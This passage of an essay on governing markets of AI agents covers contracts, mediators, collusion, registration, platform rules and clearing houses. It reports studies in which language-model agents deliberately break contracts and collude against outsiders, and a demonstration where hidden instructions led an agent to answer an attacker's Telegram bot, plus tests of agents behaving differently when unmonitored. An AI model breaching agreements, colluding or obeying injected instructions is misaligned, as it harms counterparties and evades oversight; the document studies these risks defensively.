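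Without a mechanism, selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that still cooperated fairly often, and the score fell from 0.072 to 0.021. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the score rose to nearly 1. Agents that defected or misunderstood the mechanism earned less and became rare, so the remaining agents mostly met cooperators. In one run of the common-fund game with contracts, the Qwen model started with the second-highest payoff but ended with the second-lowest, because it did worse against the models that had spread.

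The result is encouraging for operators who fear that competition will reduce cooperation. But the models didn't learn during the process, and no new ones entered. In a real market, an owner could build an agent to exploit the mechanism, and people who couldn't afford a better model might keep losing money with a weak one.

### The same contract for a cartel

Now suppose the two agents in the dilemma sell the same product, "cooperate" means keeping the price high, and "defect" means undercutting. Under the same contract, a seller that undercuts its rival owes it 1.5, so both sellers keep their prices high. They earn 2 each instead of 1, at their customers' expense, and the market would still get a perfect score on CoopEval's scale.

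The contract may make the cartel more stable than tacit collusion, which lasts only while each firm expects its rivals to retaliate. Courts generally refuse to enforce price-fixing agreements, so human cartels have to police themselves. A contract that pays out automatically removes that need. A mediator could do the same by setting the price for every seller that delegates to it. The theorem applies to cartels too, because it requires only that the players, who don't include the customers, prefer the new outcome.

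*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) treats collusion as a separate danger for this reason, and describes it as secretive cooperation that harms others. Collusion can do harm even when the colluders gain little. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) includes a game in which four agents collect apples and keep a river clean. When two agents colluded, most of the harm came from holding back the other two rather than from the colluders' own gains.

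Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge the risk and advise caution in using their results. In the later article, Tewolde argues that tests should measure who benefits from cooperation and who is made worse off by it. The team is now studying whether stronger agents exploit weaker ones, whether a mechanism can support useful cooperation without helping agents collude against outsiders, and how well the mechanism works against deceptive opponents. The researchers also plan to move from simple games to longer tasks with incomplete information and to markets for agents.

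Tewolde also proposes "mechanism cards", based on the documents that AI companies publish about their models. A card would list what a mechanism needs to work, what its designers have proved about it, which version they tested, how well it performed and how it failed. The card for the contract above would list the need for somebody to observe both agents' actions and be able to collect 1.5. It should also include a warning that rival sellers could use the contract to fix prices. But a card can only list failures that somebody has looked for, and a designer who tests only the participants' payoffs won't find the price-fixing problem.

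A written contract at least gives the operator something to inspect, unlike tacit collusion. The operator could refuse to enforce payments that depend on what a seller charges its customers, or require the consent of everyone a contract affects, including customers, who would reject a cartel. Sellers might respond by disguising the agreement, for example as a limit on output, or by moving it to a public blockchain where no operator reviews it.

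### Agents that write their own contracts

Samuele Marro, who leads a project funded by the British research agency ARIA, says in ARIA's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* that agents in the project have negotiated useful contracts and turned them into smart contracts on a blockchain. Negotiations that take people months could take agents seconds, so agreements too small to be worth a lawyer's time might become practical. Marro next wants to let up to a thousand agents negotiate together and design whole interaction protocols.

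Marro also says that the resulting enforcement systems "cannot be undermined", which is too strong. A smart contract can reliably move money that it holds, but it can't detect whether a parcel arrived or a report was any good. Somebody has to supply that information, which could be false. The code can also differ from what the agents meant.

Another problem in larger groups is that one party's agreement may be worthless unless all the others agree too. For example, a developer who needs ten adjoining plots has little use for nine. *Smart Contracting in Network Markets* (Duffie and Wang, 2026) analyses a protocol in which contracts become binding only if every firm approves the terms offered to it. In the model, firms immediately agree on efficient contracts. This result assumes that firms bargain rationally, which language models don't always do.

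In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested contracts that agents wrote themselves. Two copies of a model each had to cross a board of coloured squares, using a chip of the matching colour for every move. On some boards, each player needed two chips from the other. Players could promise to supply chips for each other's moves and then break the promise. In some games they first negotiated a contract, which another model turned into a short program that transferred the chips automatically.

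On these boards, both players finished 61% of the time without a contract and 79% with a contract in code. With a contract in ordinary language, they finished only 46% of the time, although a judge model read the negotiation and enforced its interpretation of the agreement. Players wrote similar terms either way, usually covering fewer chips than they needed. With ordinary-language contracts, however, they made fewer further trades, often explaining that the contract already covered them. So a contract can do harm by giving agents false confidence. The models were mostly from 2025, and all but one were run once per board.

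The form of the contract also affected who gained. On boards where one player could finish alone and the other needed help, contracts in code raised the weaker player's reward by 68% and did not significantly change the stronger player's. Under a third kind of contract, which let players promise each other part of their final points, only one player received any points on 39% of these boards.

### Who enforces a contract and who judges it

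When nobody enforces a contract, agents often break it. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol play customers and suppliers in an 11-week catering deal. The other party was a program that kept its side of the contract unless the model broke it first. The models broke the contract in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and role. The rate was highest for GPT-5.6-Sol as a customer, which typically withheld the last payment after all the food had arrived, when the supplier could no longer retaliate.

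The researchers ruled out difficult terms as the main reason for the breaches, because the models broke easy contracts about as often as hard ones. Using an AI-assisted reading of the models' reasoning, they classed 94% of customers' breaches and 56% of suppliers' as deliberate. Telling the models not to be the first to break a contract, or that they would meet the same partner again, cut the breach rate to between 3% and 13%. But the models also earned less, so an owner who cares only about profit has a reason to leave such instructions out.

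The models also had trouble negotiating. About 15% of the contracts they agreed on left at least one party worse off than it would have been with no deal, mostly where prices and deliveries were highly uncertain. Strict enforcement would make these contracts more harmful, because the losing party couldn't withdraw.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes preventing breaches instead of compensating for them. An agent works inside a program called the Airlock, which controls its access to money, documents and tools. Before each action, the agent has to supply a mathematical proof that the action keeps to the contract. The Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails. Checking a proof is easy even when finding one is hard, so the Airlock can be a fairly simple program that both parties inspect.

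In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights and get a visa. The agent may spend at most €2,000, send a passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. It first tries to book an unrated hotel that pays the agency a commission, and the Airlock blocks the booking. The hotel is then rated 5, and requesting another rating gives the same result. Once the agent proves that the bookings and visa are complete, the Airlock pays the agency €300 that it has held since the start, which prevents the family from withholding the money and the agency from collecting it early.

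No formula can determine whether a hotel is good, so the parties choose an "expert" when they sign, such as a particular model with a particular prompt, and treat its verdict as the truth. A hotel that knew which model they had chosen could tailor its photos and reviews to it. The parties must also trust the Airlock's descriptions of its tools, for example that a booking tool caps the charge. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement can't repair an agreement with the wrong terms, and so far their method covers only one agent under one contract.

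These arrangements leave enforcement and judgement to different parties:

| Arrangement | Who enforces it | Who judges whether an agent complied |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The other agent, by retaliating | The other agent |
| Payment contract in CoopEval | The experiment's software | The same software, which sees every action |
| Mediator in CoopEval | The mediator, by acting for the agents | Nobody, unless someone checks that it follows its plan |
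| Ordinary-language contract in Wyse and colleagues' game | The game's software | A judge model |
| Smart contract | The blockchain | The code, using facts that somebody supplies |
| Proof-carrying contract | The Airlock | A proof checker, plus the chosen expert |

An operator that enforces contracts or acts as a mediator should not profit from the outcome. A marketplace that earns a commission on completed sales, for example, has a reason to judge that sellers delivered what they promised. AI agents generally can't be parties to a lawsuit, so when an agent owes more than it has deposited, the victim has to recover the rest from the agent's owner.

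### Choosing which agents to deploy

The game starts before any agents meet, when their owners choose models, prompts and tools. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, argue that a platform should influence this choice too. In one of their invented examples, two owners each choose an expensive or a cheap model to negotiate a contract, and the second owner can gain bargaining power by adding a tool that looks up market prices. In equilibrium, both choose the cheap model, the second adds the tool, and each gets a payoff of 3.90. Both would do slightly better with expensive models and no tool.

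If the platform bans the tool, the owners still choose cheap models but get 4.62 and 3.85. Their total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second owner is slightly worse off, having lost a bargaining advantage. A platform that looked only at the total would count the ban as a success.

A platform can sometimes change what owners choose by promising a payment it never has to make. Suppose two owners must choose between ordinary language and a structured format for their agents' messages. Each prefers a different format, but both lose if their choices don't match. The platform can promise a large bonus to an owner who chooses ordinary language when the other doesn't. Both then choose ordinary language and neither earns the bonus, but the platform has decided which owner gets their preferred format.

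Madmon and Tennenholtz tried the idea on data from bargaining between 13 models. Without intervention, each owner's best choice led to a combined payoff of 0.073. Restricting both owners to most of Google's Gemini models raised it by about 11%. Recommending particular pairs of models, with vouchers for owners who followed the advice, raised it by about 30%. Somebody would have to fund the vouchers, which would cost roughly a third of that gain.

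The first result depended on excluding one old Gemini model. With that model allowed, a second equilibrium appeared in which the owners did worse than with no restriction. The platform would therefore have to repeat the analysis whenever a new model came out, and check that owners used the models they had declared.

Madmon and Tennenholtz also consider the objection that such rules may hurt people outside the game, such as the makers of a banned tool. They suggest including those people in the game as players, or requiring that a rule leave nobody worse off. But restricting everyone to one family of AI models creates a further risk that the bargaining payoffs don't measure, because agents built on similar models tend to make the same mistakes at the same time. If the platform also sells those models, it profits from the restriction whether or not the owners do.

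## Getting agents to join and stay under the rules

If a platform bans a profitable tool or requires a stake, owners can avoid the rule by sending their agents elsewhere. Owners who cheat have an obvious reason to leave, but honest owners may leave too, because safeguards take time and money.

### Why careful agents lose business

Suppose a job costs an agent 10 cents. Safety checks cost another 2 cents, and an agent that skips them causes 5 cents of harm on average.

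| Cents per job | Careful agent | Careless agent |
|---|---|---|
| Price that covers the agent's costs | 12 | 10 |
| Average harm | 0 | 5 |
| Buyer's total cost if the buyer suffers the harm | 12 | 15 |
| Buyer's total cost if somebody else suffers it | 12 | 10 |

Buyers who would suffer the harm prefer careful agents to careless ones, but only if they can tell them apart. Otherwise they choose on price, and careful agents lose business. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues warn of such a race to the bottom and suggest safety certificates so that careful agents can charge more. They concede that the costs and risks of a complex task can't always be estimated in advance, which limits what a certificate can guarantee.

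When the harm falls on someone other than the buyer, even a perfect certificate doesn't help, because a well-informed buyer still saves 2 cents by choosing the careless agent. A marketplace could charge careless agents 5 cents a job for the harm they cause. That would raise their price from 10 cents to 15, but they could avoid the charge by moving to a marketplace without one.

### When the venue profits from the harm

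A marketplace may also have its own reasons to allow a harmful practice. Financial exchanges could end the race for speed by collecting orders over a brief interval and matching them all at once, but the large exchanges have not adopted this design. Budish, Lee and Shim (2024) try to explain why in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*.

American exchanges earn little from trading fees. In 2015 the average fee was a hundredth of a cent per share for each side of a trade. That year the three main exchange groups earned between $675 million and $790 million from selling fast data feeds and renting space for traders' computers next to the exchanges' own. Budish and colleagues put the figure for 2022 at $1.3–1.5 billion. Batching would make these services much less valuable.

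In their model, each exchange chooses whether to keep the old design or adopt batching. Take three equal exchanges and six fast trading firms, and let the profits from speed races be worth 100 per period. The exchanges together can collect at most 30 of this, because the trading firms can take their business elsewhere. The model then gives these profits:

| Exchanges that adopt batching | Profit of each adopter | Profit of each other exchange |
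|---|---|---|
| None | – | Up to 10 |
| One | More than 83 | 0 |
| Two or three | 0 | 0 |

An exchange that reforms alone wins all the trading and can charge for removing a cost that traders bear. Once a rival copies it, competition drives trading fees to zero, and both exchanges have also lost their income from speed. The exchanges are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma in which "cooperating" means keeping the harmful race for speed.

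Whether they keep it depends on how quickly rivals can copy. Let ρ be the share of an exchange's long-run profits, in today's money, that it would earn before anyone copied it. The old design can last if

ρ × (profit of a lone reformer) ≤ (profit from selling speed).

With profits of 83 and 10, it can last if ρ is at most about 12%. At an interest rate of 5%, a ρ of 12% corresponds to roughly two and a half years. Rivals could probably copy a market design sooner than that.

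Investors could in principle pay for a better exchange themselves. But the race costs them only about 0.005% of what they trade, too little for most of them to act on, although it adds up to around $5 billion a year in share markets. The only exchange to propose a full solution was the Chicago Stock Exchange, which had little to lose because it was small and earned little from speed. Larger exchanges opposed its 2017 proposal. The group that owns the New York Stock Exchange then bought the Chicago exchange and withdrew the proposal in 2018.

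### How far this applies to agent platforms

An agent platform has the same conflict of interest as a stock exchange if it sells faster access or earns a commission on sales that dishonest listings bring in. American rules allow every share to trade on every exchange and forbid an exchange to execute a trade at a worse price than another exchange is offering. Traders can therefore treat all the exchanges as one market, and business flows to the better design. Without similar rules, an agent platform could not count on winning the market if it were the only one to reform.

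Agent marketplaces have no comparable rules. A safer marketplace might struggle to attract buyers and sellers because each group would wait for the other to join. Owners may also be unwilling to give up a good reputation that they can't transfer. Agents could make switching easier by searching many marketplaces at once, although most models in the Magentic Marketplace experiment contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw.

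Adoption also depends on who benefits from the reform. Traders would move to a batching exchange because they themselves pay for the speed race. Buyers might likewise move to a marketplace that checks sellers' listings. But if a rule protects people outside the market, neither buyers nor sellers gain by following it, and a venue that adopts it alone will probably lose business.

Agent platforms may in one respect have a stronger incentive than exchanges to offer better rules. Budish and colleagues note that online platforms for event tickets, ride-sharing and holiday lets commonly charge 10–30%, because their users can't switch as easily as share traders. If agent platforms are similar, one that attracted users with better rules might keep profiting after rivals copied those rules.

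Budish and colleagues recommend a regulatory "push" that makes it worthwhile for one exchange to adopt a new market design first. A regulator could forbid rivals to copy the design for a year or two, or reduce the cost of getting approval. One new exchange reportedly raised over $100 million before regulators approved it. Forbidding copying would defeat the purpose of a safety rule, since it would leave everyone on the other platforms unprotected. Reducing costs suits agent markets better, but a push works only if users want what the first platform offers. When the harm falls on outsiders, the regulator would probably have to require the rule on every platform.

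### How open a market for agents can be

Barriers around the market can also keep harm in and unregulated agents out. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which agents trade with one another. They classify these economies by origin (deliberate or accidental) and by permeability, meaning how much events inside the economy and events outside it can affect each other.

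| | Permeable | Mostly sealed |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | A designed market with controlled links to ordinary money and services | A test environment for new agents |
| Accidental | Agents simply take part in the existing economy | Agents trade mainly with one another because dealing with people is impractical |

They expect the economy to develop by accident and to be permeable unless somebody intervenes. Permeability can vary by sector, so that agents in a high-risk field must first pass tests in a sealed environment while others start work immediately.

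A special currency for agents could partly insulate their owners from financial losses. Suppose two people's agents want the same hotel room, and one gives it up for some of this currency, which it later spends on a request that matters more to its owner. If the currency collapses, the owner loses bargaining power but no savings. This protection weakens as the currency becomes easier to exchange for ordinary money, but without any exchange the agents could not pay the hotel. Tomašev and colleagues therefore say that "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless".

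Their later paper on AGI safety proposes controlling what passes between the agents and the outside world instead of cutting them off completely. Agents would get outside data through approved connections, not directly from the web. A person would check their code, payments and messages before they could affect anything real. Barriers would also separate smaller markets within the system, so an agent that runs code, for example, would have to go through a monitored gateway to reach an agent with access to data.

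Tomašev and colleagues call the remaining difficulty the leakage problem, meaning that any channel that makes the market useful can also let out harm. Human checks illustrate the problem. If each payment takes two minutes to review, 10,000 payments a day require 333 hours of review, or about 42 full-time reviewers. The operator could exempt small payments, but agents could then split large ones. It could also let software do most of the reviewing, but the checks would then be only as reliable as the software. Tomašev and colleagues suggest first testing several designs on narrow, controllable uses.

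Gates also add cost and delay, which gives owners another reason to go elsewhere. In return, a well-run market can offer services such as verified counterparties and reliable records. Tomašev and colleagues think people may come to use sandbox economies mainly for this kind of infrastructure. It would attract owners who worry about being cheated, but not those who plan to cheat.

### Four sources of authority

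Owners who don't join by choice will follow the rules only if somebody with authority over them requires it. The requirement could come from a platform, an industry standard, a law that makes people check agents' registration, or a public regulator.

| Source | Whom it binds | What an agent loses by refusing | Who can change the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A platform's terms | The platform's users | Access to that platform | The platform |
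| An industry standard | Firms that adopt it | Easy connection to those firms | The standard's committee or board |
| A legal duty to check registration | Everyone in the country who deals with agents | Most of its customers | Lawmakers |
| A public regulator | Firms that the law covers | Permission to operate | The regulator, within its legal powers |

**Platforms.** A platform can act fastest, since it can change its terms and expel an agent the same day, but its authority covers only what happens on the platform. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Australian government commissioned and published in August, bases its whole framework on this limit. A company that runs its own team of agents to process insurance claims can control all of them. If it sends an agent to a shared marketplace, it depends on rules it has to negotiate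 with others. On the open internet, its agent deals with strangers under no central authority.

At each step, new kinds of failure appear and the company controls fewer of the remedies. Reid and colleagues use these three levels to work out who could deal with each risk, and point out gaps that neither single companies nor voluntary groups can fill. They don't recommend policies, and the publication doesn't commit the government to any.

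**Industry standards.** The main message standards no longer belong to single companies. Anthropic contributed MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), which the Linux Foundation, a non-profit home for open-source software, set up that December. Google's A2A followed on 27 August 2026, as A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) announced. Eight companies and organisations founded the Agentic AI Foundation as "platinum" members, the top tier. Its Governing Board sets the foundation's direction and the governance structure for its projects, and appointed its Technical Committee. Each project's governance model is meant to define how its standard can change.

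The Agentic AI Foundation reports that membership grew from 247 organisations in August to 305 in October. But these standards cover how agents connect, not how they treat their customers. They also make it easier for agents to leave a strict marketplace, because they make it easier to connect to any other.

Visa and Wells Fargo joined the Agentic AI Foundation in August, and companies have proposed many protocols for agent payments. Hadfield and colleagues observe that these protocols mostly standardise how a transaction happens and do nothing to stop a rogue agent from accumulating money. They also warn that very strict limits on payments could push agents towards less regulated finance, including cryptocurrencies.

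An identity standard comes closer to a rule about who may take part. The Agent Name Service, which joined the Linux Foundation in November 2026, links each agent to an internet domain that its operator controls. It's FOSS's *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation* reports that a platform can use it to check whether an agent's registration is still valid. But platforms have to add this check themselves and decide what the agent may do, so an agent with a revoked registration can still trade on platforms that don't check.

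**A legal duty to check.** In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes to close that gap by penalising anyone who deals with an agent without checking that its registration is valid. Employers in many countries already have to check that new employees may legally work there, and banks have to check that business customers are properly registered. With a similar rule for agents, the state wouldn't have to find every unregistered agent, because potential customers would turn them away. Revoking an agent's registration would quickly make it commercially useless, so Hadfield describes revocation as a kind of "off-switch".

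The duty makes careless agents less attractive to buyers only if they expect to be caught ignoring it. If a buyer saves 2 cents a job by using an unregistered agent and has a one-in-twenty chance of being caught, the fine would have to be more than 40 cents to outweigh the saving. The check also has to be automatic, since agents may make thousands of deals a day. Foreign agents would have to register too if they wanted customers in the country, but two agents abroad could still harm people in the country without dealing with anyone who had a duty to check.

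Hadfield accepts that private registries are possible but argues that they can bind only their own members and the parties to a deal. If an agent harms someone who never dealt with it, that person needs a public record of whom to sue. Companies are the model, because anyone can look up where to send them legal papers without tracking down their shareholders.

The workshop design that Hadfield helped write up in August 2026 is less demanding because it needs no new law and lets each party decide whether to check an agent's identity. Industry could therefore start sooner, but careless agents would keep the customers who don't check. The voluntary version may be a sensible first step towards the legal one, because industry would build the technology that the law would later require.

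Werbach's *Agents, Inc* adds a reward for registering. Owners of registered agents would get limited liability, which caps what they can lose and should attract owners who would otherwise stay away. As a backstop, courts could remove the cap. But if a registered agent holds assets worth 30 and causes damage of 100, its victims could bear the other 70. Requiring agents to carry insurance would reduce this problem but would also make registration less attractive.

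No country seems close to a general duty of this kind. Hadfield found no registration system specifically for AI in the United States, while China registers algorithms and chatbots. Hadfield and colleagues report that Argentina's Congress is considering a bill for companies that people own but only agents run, and that a similar proposal was made in Delaware in July 2026. Such laws would give some agents a legal identity without requiring anyone else to check it.

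**Public regulators.** A regulator can bind every platform at once, so that none loses business to a laxer rival in the same country. But it may lack the knowledge to write good rules, because most of the expertise is inside AI companies. Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have therefore proposed that the government set the result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private firms to work out the detailed requirements. Each AI company would then choose one of these firms as its regulator.

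The participation problem arises here too, because companies may choose the most lenient firm, much as agents may choose the most lenient marketplace. The government would have to withdraw the licences of firms whose customers kept missing the target. To do so, it would need to measure the result itself, which is much harder for a vague harm such as market instability than for accidents.

### Disputes between platforms

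For now, platforms have the most direct control over agents. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects this to lead to a few platforms that each govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them.

Suppose a traveller's agent on one platform buys a ticket from a seller's agent on another. The traveller's platform treats a paid booking as final, but the seller's platform allows cancellations for an hour. The price rises within that hour, and the seller's agent cancels. Both agents have followed their own platform's rules, and neither platform can overrule the other.

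Courts and card companies can already deal with some of these cases. Baronchelli's argument is strongest where no single deal caused the harm. An owner is bound by a bargain they authorised an agent to make, but when thousands of agents bargain, they settle on going prices and standard terms that nobody authorised. In experiments by Baronchelli and colleagues, groups of language models had to agree on names for things, and a group could develop a strong preference for one name even when no agent had shown that preference alone. If sellers' agents drifted in the same way towards treating every booking as one the seller could cancel, travellers would be worse off and would have nobody in particular to sue.

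Operators of separate platforms would also find such patterns harder to see. In April 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used pricing programs that tracked each other's prices, and a biology book was eventually listed at more than $23 million. Amazon could at least see both sellers. If they had been on different platforms, each operator would have seen only one seller responding to an outside price.

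Baronchelli prefers dividing powers among different institutions, as markets do, to the single ruler that the philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought was the cure for disorder. For agents, this could mean that a standards body decides what platforms must record, a registry verifies owners, an independent tribunal hears disputes between platforms, and a regulator enforces the tribunal's rulings. No single institution could then both write a rule and decide who had broken it. This arrangement would be slower than a single operator, and it would fail if platforms could ignore the tribunal, so at least one institution needs legal power over all the platforms.

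Most of these institutions don't exist yet. Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026) similarly say in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’* that there are still no adequate institutions for assigning responsibility when agents help produce decisions with collective consequences.

### Who may change the rules

A company can keep control of a shared standard for some time after giving it away. Three of the five people on the first steering committee of the Agent Name Service work for GoDaddy. GoDaddy sells domain names, and the service requires every agent's operator to have one. The website It's FOSS reports that the project must hold an election within a year, after which no company may hold half or more of the seats. The project's charter also says that meetings should be open and decisions visible to the public.

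Such safeguards protect companies from one another better than they protect the people the rules affect. Baronchelli cites research in which AI assistants choosing between comparable products or academic papers favoured descriptions written by a language model. If a marketplace lets such assistants draw up shortlists, people who write their own applications may lose out. These people don't use the marketplace or belong to any standards body, and open meetings will do little to help them if they never learn that a rule contributed to their rejection.

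A public regulator can consult everyone before changing a rule, but the best-organised objectors tend to be those who profit from the existing one. Large exchanges had the money and the motive to fight Chicago's proposal, while each investor who might have gained from it stood to save only a tiny fraction of a trade's value. A right to object therefore has to come with a body, such as a consumer agency, whose job is to speak for people whose losses are small or unnoticed.

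Before making an important change, an operator could publish the new rule along with an estimate of who would gain and lose by it, including people who don't use the market. An outside body could hear objections and would have to decide by a fixed date, so that opponents couldn't block a change by delaying the decision. The operator could make urgent security fixes at once, but they would expire after a few weeks unless the outside body approved them.

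## Checking whether the risk has fallen or moved

An operator that publishes an estimate of who will gain and lose by a new rule should later check whether the estimate was right. Its own records can't settle the matter, because trade that leaves the venue takes its harm out of the records. A fair check has five steps:

1. Before looking at any results, write down whom the rule could affect, what counts as harm to them and how to measure it.
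2. Measure harm inside the venue and in the places where its trade might go.
3. List everything that people depend on now but didn't before the rule.
4. Invite hostile participants to attack the rules.
5. Work out what happens if the operator fails.

### An illustrative calculation

As an illustration, suppose that trade between agents in a market causes harm of 100 a year. New rules would cut this to 20 if all the trade stayed, but 40% of the trade moves elsewhere and causes harm at the old rate. Traders also come to depend on the market's operator, which has a 2% chance each year of a failure that would cause harm of 1,000.

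| Source of harm | Calculation | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Trade that stays | 60% × 20 | 12 |
| Trade that leaves | 40% × 100 | 40 |
| Failure of the operator | 2% × 1,000 | 20 |
| Total | | 72 |

Harm from trade falls from 100 to 52, and the risk that the operator fails adds 20, for a total of 72. The rules are still worth having, with a leverage of 28. But the operator's records show harm falling to 12, because they leave out the 40 that moved to other venues and the 20 that became the risk of operator failure.

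If a share *x* of the trade leaves, the total is

20(1 − *x*) + 100*x* + 20 = 40 + 80*x*.

This reaches 100 when 75% of the trade leaves, and the gain disappears. That threshold depends on a failure costing 1,000 however much trade remains. If the cost shrank in proportion to the trade, a failure would add only 12 in the example, for a total of 64. The rules would then do some good until everybody had left.

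The example also assumes that the trade that leaves is typical. That is optimistic, because owners who cheat have the most reason to leave. Suppose the 40% that left had caused 70 of the original 100. The rules then cut the remaining 30 by four fifths, to 6, and the total is 6 + 70 + 20 = 96. This is barely below the original 100, although the operator's records look even better than they did in the example.

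The share of trade that leaves is probably the easiest of these numbers to estimate, at least where owners use the same registered identity at several venues. Harm at the other venues is harder to estimate, and the chance of operator failure is harder still. In the original example, the gain disappears if that chance is 4.8% instead of 2%. An operator with a 5% chance of failing each year would still have a 36% chance of lasting 20 years without a failure, so even a long clean record would not rule out a risk that high, and agent marketplaces don't have long records.

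### Whom to count and what to compare

An evaluator who decides whom to count after seeing the results can leave out whichever group did badly. Deciding at that point how to treat payments between groups can also hide a loss. If a rule lets sellers overcharge buyers by 10, the buyers lose 10 and the sellers gain 10, so an evaluator who adds the two will find no harm. It is safer to report each group's gains and losses separately, and to say beforehand which losses count as harm.

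Applying a rule to half of a market and using the other half for comparison can make a useless rule look effective, because the rule may only move harm from one half to the other. Suppose each half starts with harm of 50, and the rule's only effect is to move 20 into the half where it doesn't apply. Harm is then 30 where the rule applies and 70 where it doesn't, so the rule appears to prevent 40, but the total is still 100. Comparing markets that don't share traders avoids this problem, though such markets may differ in other ways.

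Rival venues have little reason to hand over their logs, but an evaluator can make test purchases there and ask payment companies how often buyers dispute a charge. Some trade also leaves a governed marketplace without any agent's owner deciding to move it. Reid and colleagues describe how another party can lead an agent away, for instance by giving it a link to an outside service. In a demonstration they cite, researchers at Zenity Labs used hidden instructions to make an agent open a new chat connection and answer messages from an attacker's bot over Telegram. The marketplace's log would show only a conversation that stopped, so the evaluator should find out where, if anywhere, a sample of abandoned negotiations continued.

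### Attacking the rules on purpose

Ordinary participants may take months to find a weakness that a determined cheat would find in a day. Reid and colleagues recommend joint exercises in which several organisations test their agents together, with one agent deliberately compromised. Testing each agent alone wouldn't show how a malicious instruction spreads from one to the next. The testers should also include people who try to make money within the rules, for example by splitting payments to avoid review or by replacing an identity with a bad reputation with a new one.

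A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but failed attacks are only weak evidence that none does. If testers make 300 random attempts and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, software making 100,000 attempts a day would succeed about a thousand times a day. Real attackers also choose their attempts rather than making them at random, and an agent that behaves well in a test may behave differently when there is more to gain. Reid and colleagues describe a partial remedy, in which testers tell an agent in some tests that somebody is monitoring it and in others that nobody is, with everything else the same. If its behaviour changes, its good behaviour when monitored is poor evidence of what it will do in the market.

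Test results also go out of date. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a booking agent passes its tests in a marketplace with a handful of similar agents. Six months later it is competing with dozens for scarce slots, and the others have changed their strategies. The operator has to repeat the tests as the market changes. It should also keep some tests the same, because otherwise it can't tell whether an agent has changed or only its surroundings.

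### Risk that moves to the operator

Finance has the longest record of traders relying on a central institution to protect them from one another. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, such as electricity or a loan. Two traders who make such a contract directly may each lose money if the other goes bankrupt. A clearing house, or central counterparty (CCP), replaces their contract with two new ones, buying from the seller and selling to the buyer. If one trader fails, the clearing house still has to pay the other.

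To afford this, the clearing house collects a deposit called margin from its members, the firms that trade through it, and asks for more when prices move against them. Members also pay into a shared default fund. When a member fails, the clearing house first uses that member's deposit, then typically some of the clearing house's own capital, and then the other members' money.

Clearing can reduce exposure, the amount a trader stands to lose if others fail, because it cancels debts that run in a circle. If A owes B 10, B owes C 10 and C owes A 10, a clearing house that stands between them can cancel all three debts. But two traders who deal directly can also cancel debts across different kinds of contract. Suppose B owes A 100 on credit derivatives and A owes B 80 on interest rate derivatives. A can lose at most 20 if B fails. If only the credit derivatives move to a clearing house, the clearing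 house owes A 100, A still owes B 80, and the two debts no longer cancel. The two traders' combined exposure rises from 20 to 180.

Duffie and Zhu (2011), in *Does a Central Clearing Counterparty Reduce Counterparty Risk?*, worked out which effect is larger. In the simplest version of their model, *N* dealers trade *K* kinds of derivative in equal amounts, and gains on one kind are unrelated to gains on another. Before any deposits, a dealer's average exposure is proportional to

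(*N* − 1)√*K*

without clearing, and to

(*N* − 1)√(*K* − 1) + √(*N* − 1)

if one kind goes through a clearing house. The square roots appear because unrelated gains and losses partly cancel when a dealer can add them together. Clearing one kind reduces exposure only if *K* is less than *N*²/(4(*N* − 1)). With four kinds of derivative, that takes at least 15 dealers.

For ten dealers and four kinds of derivative, the model gives these results:

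| Arrangement | Relative exposure of each dealer |
|---|---|
| No clearing | 18.0 |
| One kind cleared | 18.6 |
| Each kind cleared in a separate house | 12.0 |
| All four cleared in one house | 6.0 |

The arrangement with the lowest exposure also makes every dealer depend on the same institution. Agent marketplaces that each require a deposit may face a similar choice. An owner can't use a deposit at one marketplace to cover a debt at another, so a shared deposit system would tie up less money, but its failure would affect every marketplace at once.

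### What clearing houses have done in practice

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, concluded in *Incentives to centrally clear over-the-counter (OTC) derivatives* (2018) that reforms after the 2008 crisis were succeeding in promoting central clearing. This is evidence that traders adopted the rules, but whether the rules reduced risk depends on what happens when somebody defaults.

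The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, compared two such cases in *Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart* (2018). When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, it had 66,390 interest rate swaps with a face value of $9 trillion at a London clearing house. Closing them used about a third of Lehman's margin, and neither the clearing house nor its other members lost anything.

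In September 2018 a single Norwegian trader, Einar Aas, did more damage with a far smaller portfolio. Aas had bet that Nordic and German electricity prices would move closer together, but they moved apart. Selling the position left a loss of €114 million beyond the collateral. Nasdaq Clearing, the Swedish house that had cleared the trades, covered €7 million from its own capital and the remaining €107 million from a fund that its other members had paid into. Nasdaq Clearing had halved Aas's margin on the assumption that the two prices would keep moving together, and had asked for no extra margin even though his position was very large for a shrinking market. Nobody has established why it set his margin this way, but BIS mentions a suggestion that clearing houses sometimes consider their competitors when setting margins.

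Clearing houses themselves have rarely failed. BIS's *CCP failures* (2018) counts three cases in 50 years, in Paris in 1974, Kuala Lumpur in 1983 and Hong Kong in 1987. This low count is little guide to the damage a failure would do today. *The Failure of a Clearinghouse* (Bignon and Vuillemey, 2020), a study of the Paris case, warns that clearing houses have since become extremely large and connected to all the major banks.

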